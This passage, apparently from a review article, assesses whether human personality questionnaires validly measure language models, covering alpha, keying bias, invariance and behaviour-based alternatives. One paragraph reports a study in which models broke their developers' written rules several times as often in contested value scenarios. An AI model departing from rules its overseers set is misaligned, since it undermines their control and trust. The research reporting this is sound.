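A low correlation can result from a flawed task. The card game is a doubtful test of risk-taking in a language model because the model's instructions are to maximise its points, and that problem has a correct answer. If 31 cards earn 10 points each and one card costs 250, the expected total is highest at six or seven cards. A model that chooses 15 has miscalculated, so its choice doesn't show whether it tends to take risks.

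Jung and colleagues' letter scores have a similar weakness. Their published list of stereotypically female words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Suppose two 300-word letters, one about a woman and one about a man, each contain ten other words from the list. The woman's letter also uses "her" ten times, while the man's uses "his" eight times and "him" twice. The odds of a listed word are then 20/280 in her letter and 12/288 in his, a ratio of 1.7, although only the pronouns differ. The final score averages five such ratios, which dilutes the effect. But the 16 models' scores all lie between 1.42 and 1.75, so differences in pronoun use could easily change their order. In the advice task, one dilemma about purity is whether to confront a friend who refuses to shower, which has little to do with the questionnaire's item on chastity.

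Even the result on guardedness depends on how behavior is measured. Contreras also counted phrases that signal a refusal. Self-reported guardedness correlated with this count at 0.39, about as well as self-reported verbosity did with people's ratings, although the interval just includes zero. People's ratings of guardedness correlated with the count at −0.42, and Contreras set the count aside because of this disagreement. That is reasonable if a word list is a crude way to detect refusals. But the scale is largely about refusing ambiguous requests, so it's odd that people rated models that used more refusal phrases as less guarded. They may have been rating something else, such as an evasive tone.

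These problems weaken particular results, but they don't explain why so many different tasks show so little connection between questionnaire scores and behavior. Song and colleagues also found little connection when they compared questionnaire profiles with reply probabilities.

### Evidence that self-reports can match behaviour

Assigned traits do carry over to some behaviour. The status updates that Serapio-García and colleagues collected are one example, and *Knowing But Not Doing* provides another. When four models had to pick the action that best fitted a given value, they were right 88.7% of the time, against 25% by chance. When the prompt told them to act as a person who held the value, accuracy fell by an average of 3.9 points in the model with the largest drop. The paper calls this drop "role-play resistance", but the models' choices still matched the assigned value in about 85%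 of cases.

The agreeable persona in *The Personality Illusion* had almost no effect on sycophancy, probably because the fitting response was harder to recognise than it was in the list of actions. Each action on the list was written to express one value, but nothing in a repeated moral dilemma indicates that an agreeable character should change its mind. Models seem to carry a described trait into a new task when they can recognise what the trait requires there, which is a useful ability but not a general disposition.

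Models can also report some tendencies that nobody described to them. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models on examples of risky economic choices that never named the tendency. Afterwards, the models described themselves as more willing to take risks. A self-report can therefore contain information about a model's learned behaviour, at least when training has instilled the behaviour strongly and the question asks about it directly. It is much less clear whether this holds for a trait as broad as agreeableness in a model that nobody has trained to an extreme.

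Human questionnaires are not very good at predicting single acts either. Walter Mischel argued in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) that their scores rarely correlate above about 0.30 with what people do in a particular situation. Averaging over situations helps a great deal. If a score correlates 0.20 with each of 20 acts, and the acts correlate 0.10 with one another, the correlation with their average is

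0.20 × √20 / √(1 + 19 × 0.10) = 0.53

A weak link between questionnaire scores and a single task proves little in models or in people. But Contreras averaged over responses to 20 different requests, and Jung and colleagues averaged over 200 housing prompts. The housing prompts all pose the same kind of question, so averaging them removes noise without adding much variety. Contreras's requests are more varied, so pointing out that questionnaires also predict people's single acts weakly is a poor defence there.

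### How large a correlation would count as support

Psychologists have no single cut-off for an acceptable validity coefficient, because the standard depends on the score's intended use. The table puts some correlations in more concrete terms, assuming normally distributed scores. The last column gives the number of independent models a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting each correlation at the 5% significance level.

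| Correlation | Chance that a model with an above-average score also behaves that way more than average | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 53% | 967 |
| 0.20 | 56% | 194 |
| 0.30 | 60% | 85 |
| 0.50 | 67% | 29 |
| 0.70 | 75% | 14 |

A questionnaire for models would predict behaviour about as well as human questionnaires do if its scores correlated at 0.30 with a single well-chosen task. A fair minimum for behaviour averaged over many situations seems to be 0.50. Both correlations should also be higher than the score's correlations with behaviour related to other traits, and should hold after controlling for model size. None of the comparisons between models described above meets that standard. Verbosity comes closest, at 0.40, but Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of that size would take about 50 models, twice as many as he had.

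The samples are too small to rule out modest validity for every factor. The interval for boldness, for example, reaches 0.47. A questionnaire might eventually be good enough for roughly ranking many models. Claiming that one particular model is agreeable requires much higher validity, because even at a correlation of 0.50, a third of the models with above-average scores would behave less agreeably than average.

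## Repairing human questionnaires or replacing them

Researchers who agree that human questionnaires work poorly on language models still disagree about the remedy. Some would keep the questionnaires and validate them again for every use. Others would balance positively and negatively keyed items, rewrite the items, build new tests for AI or study behaviour directly. They disagree partly because some want to simulate how people answer surveys, while others want to describe how a chatbot tends to act.

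### What each claim needs

Lin builds a "dual-validity framework" on this difference. It combines psychometrics, the study of what a score means, with the methodology of causal inference, the study of what one can conclude from an experiment. A single number from a language model often raises both problems. Suppose a researcher tells a model that everyone agrees with an opinion, and the model's agreement rating then rises. The rating may not measure anything like an opinion. Even if it does, the prompt may simply have made words of agreement more probable, without anything resembling social pressure.

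Lin separates the use of a model as a tool, for instance to code interviews, from studies of the model itself. Those studies may describe its behaviour, simulate people, or treat it as a model of human thought. Claims about human thought carry the heaviest burden, including experiments on the model's internal workings. For the other uses, Lin's companion paper, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, sets these requirements among others:

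| Evidence | Model as a tool | Describing the model | Simulating people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retest and parallel forms | If researchers will reuse the tool | Required | Required |
| Internal consistency | If the tool combines several items | Required | Required |
| Internal structure | Not applicable | Required | Required |
| How the answers come about | Not applicable | Required | Recommended |
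| Measurement invariance | Not applicable | For some comparisons between models | Before comparing scores with people's |

The review presents the demands as growing from description to simulation. The row on how answers come about rightly departs from that order, because a simulation can reproduce a population's answers without producing them as people do. The row on internal consistency is less convincing, because the workflow includes defining the unit of analysis in advance but doesn't specify whose answers must vary together when the claim concerns one model.

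Suppose an eight-item empathy scale has an alpha of 0.93 across 300 rows of data. If the rows are counselling transcripts that a model has rated, alpha is relevant because it estimates how consistently the total score separates the transcripts, but the researcher still has to compare the ratings with those of trained people. If the rows are simulated members of the public, alpha should match the value found in real people, so an alpha of 0.93 is an error in the simulation if the human alpha is 0.75. In both cases, alpha describes the transcripts or simulated people being scored, so it doesn't show whether the model itself is empathic.

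Milano and Marocco apply this standard to their simulated respondents. They argue that a simulator with the right factors but almost no noise would be a poor substitute for people. In their data, openness was the least consistent trait, as it is in people. Agreeableness was among the most stable traits on the BFI, although it is among the least consistent in people.

Any similarity in structure should also be compared with the similarity expected by chance. On the work-engagement questionnaire, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found an average congruence of 0.86 between the models' factors and people's, but chance alone would give about 0.76.

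*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compares people with "digital twins", simulations of particular individuals, item by item. When Gemma 4 31B received only demographic information, 51 of the 60 items in a Big Five inventory remained after the configural step, and 36 of those showed no evidence of different loadings. When the model instead received the people's memories of the COVID pandemic, 42 items showed no such evidence. Finding no difference does not prove that the loadings are equal, and equal loadings would not be enough to justify comparing average scores. Still, developers can use the item-by-item results to identify which items to distrust, which they can't do with a single alpha.

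*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) rejects tests of factor fit and invariance as "both trivial and irrelevant" to how well a model can simulate personality. It argues that factor models often fit badly, and invariance often fails, even between human populations. That is a fair reason not to use invariance to score the progress of weak simulators. But when invariance fails between two cultures, psychologists have reason to avoid comparing their average scores, and the same caution applies to comparing people with their simulations.

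### Keeping the human questionnaires

The case for using human constructs is strongest when a developer assigns a model a personality. If a company wants users to find its chatbot outgoing, the human idea of outgoingness is the relevant one. Serapio-García and colleagues propose validating each such use. In the announcement by St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García says there is no point in making rules "if you don't know what you're measuring or enforcing". Validation is a real test because it can fail, as it did when Jung and colleagues compared sexism and racism scores with behaviour.

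A questionnaire that passed would also save money. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* treats self-reports as cheap probes that might replace expensive behavioural tests, if researchers know when self-reports match behaviour. It distinguishes two reasons they might match. A stable state of the model may shape both, or the self-report may still be in the prompt when the model acts, and the model follows its own description. A questionnaire would predict behaviour in a new conversation only if a stable state explains the match.

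As models learn more about people, it becomes easier for them to pass tests that validate one questionnaire against others. Hsu and colleagues found that larger models reproduced the human pattern of correlations between scales more closely, but with exaggerated strength. A test that rewards strong correlations will therefore favour models that know more about people, whether or not they have the traits. Validation must also be repeated, because evidence about one model and prompt may not hold for the next version.

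A narrower repair is to keep the questionnaires but balance their keying and model the bias. Meyer and colleagues call for assessments built around "response orthogonality", their term for the share of items on which trait and bias push the answer in opposite directions. Without it, a researcher can manufacture a profile by choosing items. In their formula, a model's score is trait plus bias on forward-keyed items and trait minus bias on reverse-keyed ones, so a bias of 0.4 makes the same model look 0.8 points more neurotic on forward-keyed items than on reverse-keyed ones.

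Balancing a questionnaire takes little effort and should be routine, but it corrects only for a constant preference for one end of the scale. It does not correct for a model that always chooses the flattering answer. Meyer and colleagues themselves acknowledge that human questionnaires may lack validity for models even when balanced.

Other researchers adapt the items. *LMLPA* (2024) rewrote the Big Five Inventory around how a model uses language and had AI raters score the answers. Under the validity-guided workflow, researchers who rewrite items should keep a construct's role in the theory but drop whatever presupposes a body or a life story. Conscientiousness, for example, might become orderly answers and careful attention to instructions. They should also give the result a new name, such as "response-organisation tendency", unless they have shown that the measurement is equivalent. Otherwise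 readers will assume that the two constructs are the same because they share a name, a mistake psychologists call the jingle fallacy.

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* tried a lighter form of adaptation that avoids rewriting items. In one condition, the prompt told models to answer the original items from whatever in their own case corresponds to the human experience. Each model then has to decide what corresponds to, say, a restless night, so two models that give different ratings may have interpreted the item differently.

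Adapted items make more sense for a model, but in the studies by Tosato and colleagues and by Zierahn and colleagues, they did not make answers steadier or reproduce the human factors. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) reports a similar problem with a new questionnaire for conversational agents. In its second experiment, alpha was 0.96 for agreeableness and 0.95 for conscientiousness, but the analysis found no stable factor structure. Extraversion reached 0.77 even though its assertiveness facet had an alpha of only 0.22. The paper rightly urges caution about these figures, but a reader who saw only the three main alphas would have no reason to be cautious.

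### Building tests for AI

In their position paper, Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI and develop new ones instead. They consider it an "ontological error" to read a model's questionnaire score as a human trait, like concluding that a robot has died because a heart-rate monitor on its arm reads zero. Test developers start from a theory of how people differ, write items for a particular population, and keep the items that work in a sample from it. With a language model, the items may relate differently to the trait, and the trait itself may be the wrong category for describing the model's behaviour.

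They also complain that common studies are unlikely to refute the claim even if it is false. Average human scores on the BFI-2 lie between 2.89 and 3.66, depending on the trait. Since that questionnaire is balanced, a model that gives every item the same number scores exactly 3 on all five traits. Its scores are therefore never more than 0.66 points from the human averages, and a researcher looking for a "human-like personality" would find one even though the model's answers don't depend on the questions.

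Sühr and colleagues' argument is less radical than their paper's title. They define the error as transferring a test without establishing again that it works, and they accept that some traits of models may overlap with human ones. A human questionnaire that passed the necessary checks would meet their own standard. They disagree with Serapio-García and colleagues mainly about where to start, and they have a point, since a theory of how models differ is more likely to come from observing models than from a list of human adjectives.

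A new test still has most of the old difficulties. Sühr and colleagues themselves acknowledge that nobody has settled whether a model is an individual or a population, what a representative sample of models would be, or how to calibrate a test when the models change so quickly. They cite working memory as an example of a properly established construct, and establishing it took psychologists decades. A test calibrated on this year's models may be out of date before anyone finishes validating it.

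The questionnaire that Contreras wrote for models had excellent reliability but failed to match behaviour. In an earlier version of the analysis, he averaged items without reversing those that count against a factor, including 11 of the 29 responsiveness items. The resulting guardedness score correlated −0.42 with the correct one. He had computed the reliability coefficients on properly aligned items, so they were correct and could not reveal the scoring error in the validity analyses. Correcting the error removed a positive result for guardedness.

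Researchers could abandon human questionnaires and still keep the methods behind them. Sühr and colleagues want to keep factor analysis, invariance tests and the networks of predictions that Cronbach and Meehl proposed. Researchers would mainly lose the ability to compare models with people. Simulation studies cannot do without that comparison, because they aim to reproduce human answers. The comparison also matters for describing models. Meyer and colleagues found that models' averages on forward- and reverse-keyed items correlated positively. If they had tested only models, a defender of personality scores could have blamed the items. But the averages of 20,993 people correlated negatively on the same items, which makes that explanation much harder to defend.

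Old instruments also have safeguards, such as the MMPI's check for contradictory answers. Vasiliuk and colleagues applied the cutoff that clinicians use for people, and it separated models with solid alphas from models with untrustworthy results. The cutoff may not be exactly right for models, but a new test would normally have no such check.

### Inferring dispositions from behaviour

Researchers can also skip self-description and look for regularities in what models do. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) argues that they can detect a disposition only by varying the conditions systematically, for example by making the user confident but wrong. A single correct answer could come from sound reasoning, memory or luck.

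*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) put twelve leading models through more than 300,000 scenarios in which they had to favour one value over another, and found systematic differences between model families. Because both values are approved ones, the flattering answer is less obvious than in a questionnaire. But in the scenarios where models disagreed most, they broke their developers' written rules 5 to 13 times as often, which the paper attributes in part to contradictions and gaps in those rules. Some of what looks like character may therefore be the way each model resolves unclear instructions.

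*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) applies factor analysis to records of models carrying out tasks step by step. It reports six factors, including how consistently a model states its next step, and checks their stability by leaving out each of 12 tasks in turn. This check can detect a factor that depends on one task, but not one that depends on a few models. On one factor, high scores came mainly from three models. On the factor it calls responsibility, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o score far above the other models and Claude Opus 4.7 scores among the lowest, so the factor may partly separate older models from newer ones. Just as with any questionnaire, the name could lead readers to assume that the factor is the same trait as responsibility in humans, which would be an example of the jingle fallacy.

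Prediction in new settings is a better test. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers one underlying belief from a model's probability estimates and uses it to predict the model's decisions, then does the reverse. It also fits the statistical model on two framings of a problem and tests it on a third, and does the same with subject areas. Stronger models acted more as if they decided by whether the inferred belief passed a threshold, while predictions for weaker models got noticeably worse in new settings. Beliefs are not personality traits, and acting consistently on a belief depends partly on competence. But researchers could test a claim about a model's benevolence in the same way, by estimating benevolence in some situations and using the estimate to predict conduct in others that look different.

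Ye and colleagues point out that behavioural studies are harder to standardise, score and reproduce. Deciding which value a text expresses is itself a measurement. In *Value Portrait*, Han and colleagues took value-labelled texts from two datasets and asked people how well each text matched their own thinking. When they compared these ratings with the values those people held, only 5% of the items from one dataset and 10% from the other aligned with their labels. Of the replies GPT-4o wrote to express a chosen value, about 11% succeeded. The strict criterion may have missed weaker links, but a plausible label is clearly not enough to establish which value a text expresses. Han and colleagues instead label replies using people's value scores, which leaves open whether the same replies express the same values when a model writes them.

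### Appraising a report of high alpha

Suppose a researcher reports, "We gave a model a 12-item benevolence scale 50 times. Cronbach's alpha was 0.93, which shows a consistent benevolent disposition." The scale runs from 1 to 6, and all its items are forward-keyed.

If the items have similar variances, an alpha of 0.93 from 12 items implies an average correlation of

0.93 / (12 − 11 × 0.93) = 0.53

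So when the model rated one item higher than in other runs, it tended to rate the other items higher too. The reported alpha shows very little beyond this. It doesn't show that the ratings were high, because subtracting two points from every answer would leave alpha unchanged. It also doesn't show that they were steady across runs, because the same alpha could come from scale scores with a standard deviation of 0.075 or 0.75.

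The alpha of 0.93 does show that something linked the model's answers within a run. If the researchers had asked each item in a fresh context with the same prompt and settings, the answers within a run would have varied independently of each other, and the expected alpha would have been zero, however benevolent the model was. Most likely the model could see its earlier answers, although a setting that changed between runs could have had the same effect.

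The table lists what remains open, starting with the cheapest check.

| Open question | Analysis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| How high and how steady are the scores? | Report the mean and spread of the 50 scores | None, the data exist |
| Did earlier answers shape later ones? | Ask every item in a fresh context and compare the means | 600 short requests |
| Does benevolence rank above other values? | Add the items for the other nine values | A few thousand requests |
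| Does the model just prefer high numbers? | Add 12 reverse-keyed items | Writing and piloting the items |
| Does the score depend on wording? | Average over about 25 versions of the scale | Writing and checking paraphrases |
| Does the model pick the approved answer? | Set benevolence against equally approved values | A human sample to match the options |
| Does the score predict conduct? | Compare scores with blind ratings of varied replies, across about 30 models | Thousands of replies and many raters |
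| Does one disposition lie behind the answers and the conduct? | Train the model on a few kinds of benevolent act and test others | Training runs and access to the model |

The new reverse-keyed items might be enough to explain the high score. If the forward-keyed items average 5.0 and the reverse-keyed items average 4.6 before reverse-scoring, the estimated trait score is only 3.7, close to the midpoint of 3.5. The researchers could then stop, because the high score came mostly from a habit of giving high ratings.

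The figure of 25 versions comes from the validity-guided workflow's suggestion to repeat a measurement until the 95% interval around the mean is narrow enough, for example ±0.2. If scores vary between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.5, reaching ±0.2 takes (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.2)², or about 24 wordings. Running the original wording another 50 times would narrow the interval for that wording alone.

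Researchers need to go further down the table for some claims than for others. They don't need a behavioural study to claim that a model rates benevolence items highly across many wordings and has no general preference for high numbers. A developer who wants to know whether the model treats users kindly should begin with its replies, and may not need the questionnaire. Claiming that the model is more benevolent than most people would require human data and evidence of measurement invariance, which reruns of a single model can't supply.
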